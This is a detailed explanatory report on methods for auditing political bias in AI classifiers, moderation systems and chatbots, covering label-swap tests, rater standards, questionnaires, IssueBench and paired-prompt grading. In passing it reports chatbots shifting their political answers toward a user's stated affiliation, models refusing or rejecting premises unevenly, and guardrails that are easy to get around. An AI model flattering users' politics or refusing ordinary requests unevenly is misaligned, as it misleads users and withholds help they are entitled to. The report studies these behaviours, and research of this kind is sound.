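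Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a left lean in *reward models* trained on true and false statements. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns which kind to produce. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of statements, after removing the little political content they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set. Larger models usually leaned further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, later saw the same pattern when chatbots answered a German voting questionnaire.

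Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording could explain the models' lean, for instance if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often. A simple model based only on short runs of words showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets but no clear relationship on the others, and the cause remained unknown. The lean also varied by topic, with the models favouring the left on labour unions and the right on taxes and the death penalty.

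The finding suggests that a company could train a misinformation classifier on uncontroversial facts and still give it a political lean. But it doesn't show that the lean would cause errors, because many of the statements were opinions, which have no correct label, and a lean in scores doesn't necessarily change which posts cross a threshold.

Those models are now old and small. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer ones, but they mostly measure only parts of what an audit needs. The largest, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), covers 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. This is an outcome gap, measured only on posts that users chose to submit.

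*@Grok Is This True?* measthe accuracy of Grok and Perplexity by comparing their ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly did about as well as the humans. A sample of 100 posts is too small to compare error rates usefully by party. And because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another about a third of the time, many of the chatbots' apparent errors may be defensible answers.

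*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on thousands of claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine precision with the share of cases found. Without help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best reached 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a high score shows that the model could find the relevant summary and repeat its verdict. If PolitiFact's verdicts favoured one political side, such a system would reproduce that bias and still look nearly perfect, like the classifier that copies the raters.

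*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of German politics, comes closer to comparing errors by party. It found that a GPT model rejected false claims about the far-right AfD more strongly than those about other parties, even where its knowledge was weak. The model also showed no false beliefs about the AfD or the centre-right CDU/CSU, but some about left-leaning parties. It may be more accurate about the AfD, or it may be more likely to reject any claim about the party. We would also need to know how often it rejected true claims about the AfD to tell which.

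Errors can also distort researchers' picture of public opinion. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examined a set of tweets about abortion in which human labels put opposition at 67.5%. Three open models estimated it at between 27.9% and 43.9%, because they labelled too many tweets as taking no side. Much of that gap could come from a tendency to label both sides' tweets "neutral" at the same rate, even though the result looks like bias against abortion's opponents. If a model relabelled 35% of the tweets on each side as neutral, opposition would fall by about 24 percentage points, but support would fall by only about 6 because it started at 16.4%. The direction of such errors varies between tasks. The classifiers in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) had the most trouble with left-leaning documents, which they often labelled neutral.

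Instructions can also shift errors. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) told models to adopt political personas. Two of the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, became more sensitive to hate speech against their assigned side. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found that personas had modest effects on hate speech detection compared with model size and the group under attack. Neither result shows how the models lean without an assigned side.

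### Building a better reference standard

Most of these studies would be easier to interpret if both parties accepted the labels. Auditors can use raters from both parties, as the Twitter study did with its politically balanced ratings of news sites. The method of combining the ratings matters as much as the choice of raters.

In the example with 1,000 posts from each party, the raters who wrongly marked 90 of A's posts as violations might all support B. Counting a post as a violation only when raters from both parties mark it would then let A's supporters block those 90 labels. But if those supporters also excuse half of A's 100 real violations, the labels err in A's favor, and the perfect classifier appears to wrongly flag 50 of A's 950 "acceptable" posts and none of B's.

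Auditors can apply the same idea to software. Feng and colleagues combined their left- and right-leaning copies into one classifier, which scored 90.9 on misinformation, compared with 88.6 for the best single copy. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its analysis with models from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek that reportedly differ in political orientation, and its main findings held with all four. This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on one model's politics, though all the models could still share an error.

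An auditor can also report disagreement between raters instead of averaging their labels, most simply by calculating the error rates twice, once against each party's raters. If a classifier wrongly flags more of A's posts by both standards, label bias is a poor explanation for the gap. If the direction changes, the verdict depends on which raters the reader trusts. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, scores language models separately on different types of case, so that good results on many easy decisions don't hide poor results on disputed ones.

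*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) goes further and adjusts a model's output to match each annotator's perspective. That could help researchers describe how different people read a text. But a platform has to leave a post up or take it down for everyone, so it would still need to decide whose reading to follow.

The cleanest remedy is to test classifiers on items with verifiable answers. Records show, for example, whether a politician cast a particular vote or a subscriber confirmed an email address. An auditor can also include equal numbers of true and false items from each side. When base rates are equal, a classifier with equal error rates across the two sides also has equal precision, so Chouldechova's conflict disappears.

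Such a test leaves out the posts people argue about most, whose status no record can settle. The items from A and B also have to be equally hard to classify. If A's false claims were crude inventions and B's were misleading uses of real statistics, a classifier with no political lean would miss more of B's, and the auditor would report a bias that came from the choice of items.

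## Does the verdict change when only the political label changes?

Auditors who test a classifier on each party's own posts must make sure the two sets are equally hard to classify. A *label-swap test* avoids this problem by using the same texts for both parties. Auditors attach party A's name to one copy of a text and party B's to another, then check whether the classifier treats the copies alike. This comes close to measuring the direct effect of affiliation, because only the name differs.

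Social scientists have long studied hiring this way. They send employers fictitious applications that differ only in one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and compare the replies. American courts have described discrimination in similar terms. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the central question was whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way, with everything else equal.

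*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) turns this idea into a definition for software. A text classifier f is *counterfactually fair* if:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for x, Φ(x) is the set of altered copies of x, and ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept. Most disputes about label-swap tests concern which alterations the auditor should include in Φ.

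### From one text to an estimate

Auditors start by choosing texts, ideally from both parties and on several topics, and removing anything that names the real author. They make one copy with each party's label and one with no label. Without the unlabelled copy, they could not tell a penalty on A from a bonus for B. They submit each copy in a fresh session, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and repeat the whole process several times. For each text i, they then calculate:

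dᵢ = average result with A's label − average result with B's label

effect = average of dᵢ over all n texts

standard error = (standard deviation of dᵢ) / √n

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of texts to another. It depends on the number of texts, n. Running each text a hundred times reduces the noise in the model's answers, but it cannot show how the model would treat untested texts.

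Suppose auditors test a moderation model on 200 posts about immigration and 200 about taxes:

| | Flagged only with A's label | Flagged only with B's label | Same result with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 30 | 6 | 164 |
| Taxes | 6 | 30 | 164 |
| All posts | 36 | 36 | 328 |

Statisticians call the pairs with different results *discordant*. For immigration, the effect is (30 − 6) / 200, or 12 percentage points against A. The standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. For taxes, the effect is 12 points against B. The average over all posts is zero, even though the label changed the result for 72 of the 400 posts, or 18%. Auditors who looked only at the average would conclude that the model ignores party.

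Some of those 72 changes could be random. Auditors can check by submitting the same copy twice and counting how often the result changes. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models explain party positions, used three other models to judge the answers. On repeated identical requests, one judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 9.2% of items and another on 1.3%. If switching the political label changed 9% of verdicts, random variation could therefore explain all of those changes with the first judge but few of them with the second.

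### Labels that clash with the text

The effect of a label can depend heavily on the text, as in the invented example. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a preregistered test, meaning one whose plan was on record before the data came in. Loi took six short policy arguments, two opposing ones on each of three topics, and attributed each to different organisations. Five chat models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and a separate evaluation system called Jev rated the arguments' strength, producing 2,976 usable ratings. GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, to two arguments about American AI policy:

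| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

If GPT-6 Sol marked CODEPINK down by a fixed amount, the two differences would be equal. They differ by 0.30, a gap Loi calls an interaction between source and content. The low rating seems to come from pairing an anti-war group with a national-security argument. Loi found interactions larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but none that large for GPT-4o or Jev.

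This is good evidence that a source's effect can depend on what it appears to argue, but weak evidence about how common the effect is, because the thousands of ratings cover only six texts. Loi also had no unlabelled condition, so it is unclear whether CODEPINK's name lowered the national-security rating or the College Republicans' name raised it.

An earlier study did include a condition without a source, and it used far more texts. In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. Without a source, average agreement was generally above 90%. When the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement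 fell by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those subjects, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

Some individual cases showed larger changes. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the source became "a person from the USA", so hostility to China does not explain the pattern well. Germani and Spitale think the models predict that people will share their government's position and give lower ratings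 to statements that don't fit.

The scale may exaggerate how one-sided the effects were. When agreement starts above 90%, a label can lower it a lot but can hardly raise it.

The choice of texts can determine which side a model appears to be biased against. If a model penalises any mismatch between party and argument, an auditor who tests only left-wing arguments will find a penalty on right-wing labels. Testing only right-wing arguments would reverse the result.

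### Party labels on political statements

Germani and Spitale varied nationality. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, varied party, using 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They showed each statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B with each of four party names and with none, and repeated every run ten times. The models had to decide whether the statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the unlabelled statements:

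| Party named | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| FPÖ (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The centre-right ÖVP's name had a smaller negative effect, which was statistically significant only after they accounted for differences between statements.

The design repeats an earlier experiment with ten human coders, in which the Green label made a positive reading 22 points more likely. The same statistical method gives an increase of 45.6 points for the models. The table's figure of 13.9 points comes from the same model answers. The larger figure probably describes a typical ambiguous statement, for which a label matters most, while the smaller one also reflects statements that are clearly positive or negative whoever makes them. The smaller figure therefore better indicates how often a label would change results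 across a whole set of texts.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that models, unlike people, react to the names of centrist parties. The evidence is strong for the SPÖ, but for the ÖVP the difference between people and models is within the margin of error. People are also sometimes more suggestible than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels saying whether a human or an AI had written a comment swayed people's judgements of faulty reasoning more than they swayed models' judgements.

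A similar political pattern appears when researchers swap politicians. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 news sentences and had seven models judge the sentiment towards the person named. With six languages, this produced nearly 25 million results. The models tended to read sentences more favourably when they named left-wing or centrist politicians and less favourably when they named right-wing or far-right ones. The larger models leaned further. The study's main measure is the average entropy of the answers to each sentence:

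H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of names for which the model chose answer k. Entropy is zero if the name never changes the answer and rises as the answers become more mixed. Changes in opposite directions cannot cancel out in this measure, but it does not show which side they favour, so the researchers also compared average sentiment by party group.

Newer models show much smaller effects when the text is clear. Peters and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash to explain passages setting out German and Dutch parties' positions in the 2025 elections. Replacing the real names with labels such as "Party A" mostly made little difference. The main exception in the German data was how much the models, especially GPT-5.4, softened parties' rhetoric. They kept more of the far-right AfD's language when its name was removed, but removing the centre-left SPD's name hardly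 affected how they treated its language. However, the judges were least consistent when rating softening, and Peters and colleagues did not check their ratings against human ones.

None of these experiments tested a working moderation system. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services, but the terms it swapped referred to groups such as women and men. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* varied the politics of the moderator's persona instead of the label on the post. No published study seems to have tested a major platform's moderation system with the same posts under different party labels.

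### When changing the answer is reasonable

One of the Austrian statements reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." It is so vague that a coder deciding whether it favours immigration will reasonably want to know who wrote it. Suppose 80% of the Greens' statements this vague accompany a welcoming policy, but only 20% of the FPÖ's do. A coder who knew the true source would be more accurate if they labelled the two parties' statements differently. In the experiment, the researchers attached every party's name to every statement, so this reasonable use of party names would count as bias.

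Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied the same problem in surveys. If researchers describe an imaginary country as "a democracy", people also become more likely to assume that it is in Europe. Their answers may then reflect the assumed location instead of the type of government. A comparison has *information equivalence* if the label leaves such background beliefs unchanged:

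B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Randomly assigning people to see different versions of a text does not guarantee that their beliefs about everything the researchers meant to hold fixed will be the same across versions, because the label itself changes those beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues predict that people will update their beliefs about anything that goes along with the label in real life. A label-swap test can therefore bring back the differences between the parties that it was supposed to remove.

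They recommend checking for this with *placebo tests*, which measure beliefs that the label should not affect. An auditor could ask a moderation model how likely it is that a post's author has broken the rules before. If the estimate rises when the post carries A's label, the model may be flagging A's posts because it infers past violations from the label.

Finding that assumption would explain the label's effect but not justify it. Even if A's supporters broke the rules more often on average, a moderator who presumed guilt based on party would be punishing some people for what others had done. Whether a label should count depends on the task. It can help a researcher work out what a vague manifesto meant, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a post contains a slur or whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

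Fact-checking and rating arguments are harder to classify. Loi argues that it can be a mistake to ignore the source when nobody can check a claim directly. A conservative institute that supports a carbon tax may have suffered for saying so, and that gives others some reason to take it seriously. In one of Loi's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced this kind of reasoning. It raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's debt limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the text was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. In another test, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the text was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and its response noted that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's.

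Loi objects to mixing up three judgements: whether the source would have said this, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. Doubt about whether the source would have said something should not lower the score for the argument's strength. An auditor can ask the model to score each judgement separately. If changing the party label changes only the first score, the model is responding to an odd attribution. A change in the score for the argument's strength is much harder to defend.

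When the political label is legitimately relevant to a task, auditors can check whether the model gives it too much weight. To do this, they need texts whose authors and meanings they know. Suppose ambiguous statements are pro-immigration 50% of the time when they come from one party and 30% when they come from another, but a model classifies them as pro-immigration 90% and 10% of the time. The model gives the label too much weight, because its classifications differ by 80 points between the parties when the true difference is 20.

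Party names carry a lot of accurate information. When Peters and colleagues removed the passage about a party's position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash often answered from memory anyway. In the German data, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. The rest would have misinformed a voter, and such answers will become less accurate as parties change their policies.

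### Swaps that create false or strange texts

Changing a name can also change whether a sentence is true. "Senator Smith voted against the bill" may be true of Smith and false of Jones, so a good fact-checking model should give different verdicts. Elbouanani and colleagues dropped sentences where a swap would cause this kind of problem, such as those mentioning "US President Donald Trump". Dropping them makes the comparison fairer, but it removes many of the specific claims that fact-checkers deal with.

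The problem also affects *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested seven models with 5,600 pairs of prompts that swapped the countries involved in legally equivalent acts. Every model treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because the models refused to answer or rejected the premise more often for some countries than for others. A model that rejects a premise may be biased towards a country, or it may be correctly pointing out that the event never happened. The imbalance persisted when the researchers hid the countries' identities and used independent judges, so it is unlikely that one judge's own bias produced it.

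Swapped texts may also look odd. A demand for mass deportation with a Green Party label, for example, would rarely appear outside an experiment, so a model's reaction to it may be a poor guide to how the model treats real Green posts. *Lost in Moderation* reduced this risk by building short, neutral sentences that work equally well for either group, but such sentences are unlike most of what people post.

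### Can affiliation change on its own?

A deeper objection is that a party's views partly define it. A Green who wants to close the borders and burn more coal is hardly a Green, so it is unclear what it would mean to change the party and keep everything else the same.

Scholars of race have debated a similar problem. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the idea of detecting discrimination by imagining otherwise identical people of different races. The paper argues that "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it. Applying the word therefore requires an account of the social meanings that make up the category of race and a moral theory of what is fair, neither of which a measured difference can supply.

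Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest a way to keep the experiments by treating race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary. One of their designs measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, such as a name, and the other uses differences within a group.

Both designs suit political audits. For the first, an auditor can change "Green Party" to "Freedom Party" in the text a classifier receives and measure the effect of those words, without having to settle what a party is. For the second, an auditor could compare how a model rates moderates and hardliners with the same party label. Politicians who switch parties offer another comparison, since many of their views stay the same. Race offers few such cases, so the objection is weaker for party.

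Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question researchers' common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment". Equating the effect of a party label with disparate treatment is also doubtful. An auditor who establishes that the words "Freedom Party" raise the chance of a flag by 12 points still has to argue that the words shouldn't have that effect.

### Controls that make the test more informative

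The simplest control is a placebo swap, which changes a label without changing the politics. An auditor might replace one invented local newspaper with another, or one little-known Republican with another. If these swaps change as many results as changing the party does, the model is reacting to names in general. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) used a similar control for chatbots. The chatbots' answers moved by at most 5 points when the user claimed to be an academic researcher, but by much more when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

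Fictional speakers help separate the effect of a party from the reputations of its best-known members. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. The models' answers became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. An auditor can measure the effect of party by giving these invented people party labels. Without labels, the invented names are a useful baseline but do not test the effect of party.

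Auditors can also supply facts that a model would otherwise guess. If a model might infer a bad record from a party label, the prompt can state that neither author has broken any rules. Dafoe and colleagues found that adding such details controls assumptions about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. They had more success with stories in which chance decides the attribute being studied. A political version could say that a neutral office wrote a statement and a coin toss decided which party's spokesperson read it out. The model would then have no reason to infer the writer's meaning from the label, though few real statements come about this way.

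Telling a model to disregard the source is less promising. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract did not work. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for certain sources sometimes completely outweighed the content, and that simple instructions often failed to override them. A provider that wants a classifier to ignore party would do better to remove the label before passing the text to the classifier.

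Finally, an audit needs several labels on each side. CODEPINK and the College Republicans differ in fame, expertise and purpose as well as politics, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of being left or right. Loi also compared two German organisations on the same side of the debt debate, the AfD and the Junge Liberale, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated even those two differently. With five or ten labels per side, an auditor can check whether a model's treatment differs more between the sides than within them.

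### What a null result leaves untested

A label-swap test that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. If 10 of 400 posts are flagged only with A's label and 10 only with B's, the estimated difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.2 to 2.2 percentage points. On a platform that handles millions of posts, a 2-point penalty would affect many people. Auditors should decide beforehand the largest effect they would ignore, and claim equal treatment only if the whole interval falls within that limit in both directions.

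Even a precise estimate of zero effect applies only to the label, and a classifier may still recognise a party from its vocabulary. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and found a pattern that corresponds to party. Strengthening or removing that pattern while the model generated text changed the text. This shows that a model's internal representation of partisanship can affect its output, but the experiment does not show that it affects moderation decisions.

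Suppose a filter flags 60% of emails that contain party A's slogans and 20% of all others, and does not use the sender's stated party. If 70% of A's emails contain the slogans and none of B's do, the filter flags 48% of A's emails and 20% of B's. A label-swap test would show no effect, because the slogans stay in the text when the label changes. Targeted Victory's swap of donation links could likewise show only the effect of the links.

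*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that automated graders gave lower scores to essays in some ordinary student writing styles, even with no names or group labels attached. To test for a similar effect with political language, auditors could rewrite posts in each party's typical vocabulary while keeping the claims the same. They would need people from both parties to confirm that the versions mean the same thing, which will be difficult for pairs such as "estate tax" and "death tax", where the choice of words is part of the argument.

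Label swaps can also miss a gap caused by topics, because they change a post's label but not its topic. If a moderation model is strict about posts on immigration and lenient about posts on policing, the party that talks more about immigration will lose more posts, regardless of their labels. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare how strictly the model moderates equally serious violations on different topics, which again requires a reference standard that both parties accept.

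## Do chatbot audits measure the model or the questions?

The parties decide what a spam filter or a moderation system receives, but in most chatbot audits the auditor writes every question, so the comparison depends on the auditor's choices rather than the parties' conduct. An auditor can pick topics on which one side has the easier case, or word one side's question more angrily than the other's. The prompt may also reveal who is asking, which can change the answer. Even careful wording leaves some differences, because on certain questions one side has much more evidence.

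### Questionnaires that force an answer

Many researchers give chatbots questionnaires designed for people. A popular one is the Political Compass, an online test with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places each respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

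Chatbots often don't pick one of the options on a political test. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test and found that 10 of them told the models to pick exactly one option. When they gave ten models the test without that instruction, four never gave a valid answer, and even the model with the most valid answers gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides and only 6% were outright refusals. An auditor who forces a choice therefore discards the balanced answer that an ordinary user would have read.

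The wording of the question also mattered. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening line, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". Switching between two of these versions changed GPT-3.5's economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

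They then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write about each proposition, for instance in a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in writing. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. This one-sided pattern suggests that the format itself pushes a model towards agreeing or disagreeing. If agreement counts as left-wing on 25 of a questionnaire's 40 propositions, a model that agrees with everything will score as left-wing without having any consistent politics.

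The questionnaires still provide some evidence of a political lean, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on similar grounds, citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires. The direction of the lean therefore seems more certain than its size, although questionnaires with the same format could share a flaw.

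Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes. All but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 had guardrails against taking sides that were easy to get around. Users who never try to get around these guardrails will not see the answers that such quizzes record.

### Realistic writing requests

People ask chatbots for essays, speeches and poems far more often than they ask them to fill in a survey. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, built a test from 1.77 million opening prompts that real users had typed. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, keeping the users' misspellings. They gave each issue three framings, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", and combined them all:

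212 issues × 3 framings × 3,916 templates = 2,490,576 prompts

They ran a quarter of these prompts on eight models from late 2024 and used another language model to label the stance of each text.

With the neutral framing, every model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini was consistently positive or negative on 111 of the 212 issues. Nearly everyone would want a consistent stance on some of these, such as domestic violence, but others divide the parties.

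The choice of words may account for part of this result. GPT-4o-mini was most reliably neutral about "the ethics of abortion", "the ethics of genetic engineering" and "the societal impact of AI". It was most reliably positive about "helping the homeless", "environmental sustainability" and "the reduction of carbon emissions". All six phrases count as neutral framings, but they aren't equally open to disagreement, because the first three name debates and the last three name goals. A request for an essay on "the cost of climate regulation", also a neutral framing, might have produced a different stance from the same model.

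IssueBench can still detect differences between models, even though they behaved almost identically on most issues. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the others were clearly negative. All the models received the same prompts, so this difference came from the models rather than the questions.

To measure partisanship, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using a website where volunteers answer political questions. They scored voters and models on the same scale:

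score = share in favour − share against

On average, the models were about 0.3 away from Democratic voters and 0.8 away from Republican voters, and they were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. This is a large gap, though the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

The models were also more extreme than either party's voters on half of the issues, but this partly results from comparing texts with people. If 60% of Democrats favour a policy, the party scores +0.2. A chatbot that wrote like one typical Democrat would favour the policy every time and score +1.0.

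### Paired prompts

Auditors can ask for both sides instead of looking for a neutral wording. A *paired prompt* consists of two requests with the same form but opposite political positions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt test of two of the company's own models and four from competitors. The test combined each of 150 topics in American politics with each of nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about research, for a total of 1,350 pairs.

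Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

- *Even-handedness* compares the two answers. For an argument, the grader considers the evidence and persuasiveness of each, and for an explanation, how complete, clear and accurate each one is.
- *Opposing perspectives* records whether an answer includes counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty.
- *Refusals* records whether the model declined to do what the user asked.

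For even-handedness, the grader chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, the researchers use the probability that the grader assigns to the third option:

a pair is even-handed if P(similarly helpful) is above 0.5

score = even-handed pairs / all pairs

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
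|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers.

Those opposing views suit some requests better than others. Anthropic counts them as a sign that the model considers both sides. Röttger and colleagues also found them in IssueBench but counted them as a mild distortion, because a user who asks for an essay in favour of something hasn't asked for the case against it. A model treats the sides unequally if it adds caveats to one side's essays but not the other's.

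The even-handedness score also has no direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% leaves 81 uneven pairs out of 1,350. The left could have received the better answer in all 81, or each side in about half, and the score would be the same. An auditor can fix this by reporting the two kinds of uneven pair separately:

net lean = (pairs with a better left answer − pairs with a better right answer) / all pairs

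Audits would do best to report both figures, because large differences on individual topics can cancel out to a net lean of zero, as they did in the invented label-swap test on immigration and taxes.

The models also ran with different instructions. Claude had its usual *system prompt*, the text a company adds before every conversation, which includes an instruction to be even-handed. Grok and Llama had their own system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The ranking therefore compares particular set-ups, and users of the ChatGPT website may have received answers more or less balanced than those that earned GPT-5 its 89%.

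### The grader's own politics

A model that grades answers can have a political lean, as human raters can, and so miss the same lean in the answers. Anthropic therefore repeated part of the grading with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with the original grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 92% of pairs.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs were even-handed. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers correct for this with Cohen's *kappa*, where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

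κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, κ is about 0.56. Anthropic reports a κ of 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.1, and calls both moderate agreement. Human graders agreed on only 85% of pairs in a similar exercise.

The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or when one side's argument was noticeably better developed. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Llama's low score depends partly on how strictly the grader applies the rubric. Claude's stricter grading seems closer to what a user would want, because giving one side a vague answer and the other a full one is clearly unequal help.

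Agreement between graders cannot reveal a lean they share. The eight models in IssueBench showed very similar stances on most issues, so models used as graders could realistically share a lean. Graders from both parties would be a better check, even if they agreed less often than the models do.

### What equal treatment requires

One user might ask a chatbot for a persuasive essay arguing that the voting age should fall to 16, while another asks for one arguing that it should stay at 18. The two sides have about equal support, since the dispute is mainly about values and each side can cite some research. To treat the users equally, the model should write both essays with similar effort and polish, and qualify both to the same degree. It would treat them unequally if it ended one essay with a call to action and the other with a paragraph of objections.

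Suppose one user asks for research supporting the view that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, and another asks for research supporting the view that natural causes are responsible. The evidence strongly favours the first view. A model can present equal amounts of evidence in both answers only by leaving good studies out of the first or overstating weak ones in the second.

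"Equal treatment" can mean several things, which coincide in the first pair but not in the second:

| Standard | Voting age | Cause of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Equal willingness | Write both essays | Answer both questions |
| Equal quality | Similar evidence, style and length | Equal care and clarity, with as much evidence as each side really has |
| Equal agreement | Endorse neither position, or qualify both equally | Would misrepresent the research |
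| Accuracy | No false claims in either essay | State that the evidence favours human causes |

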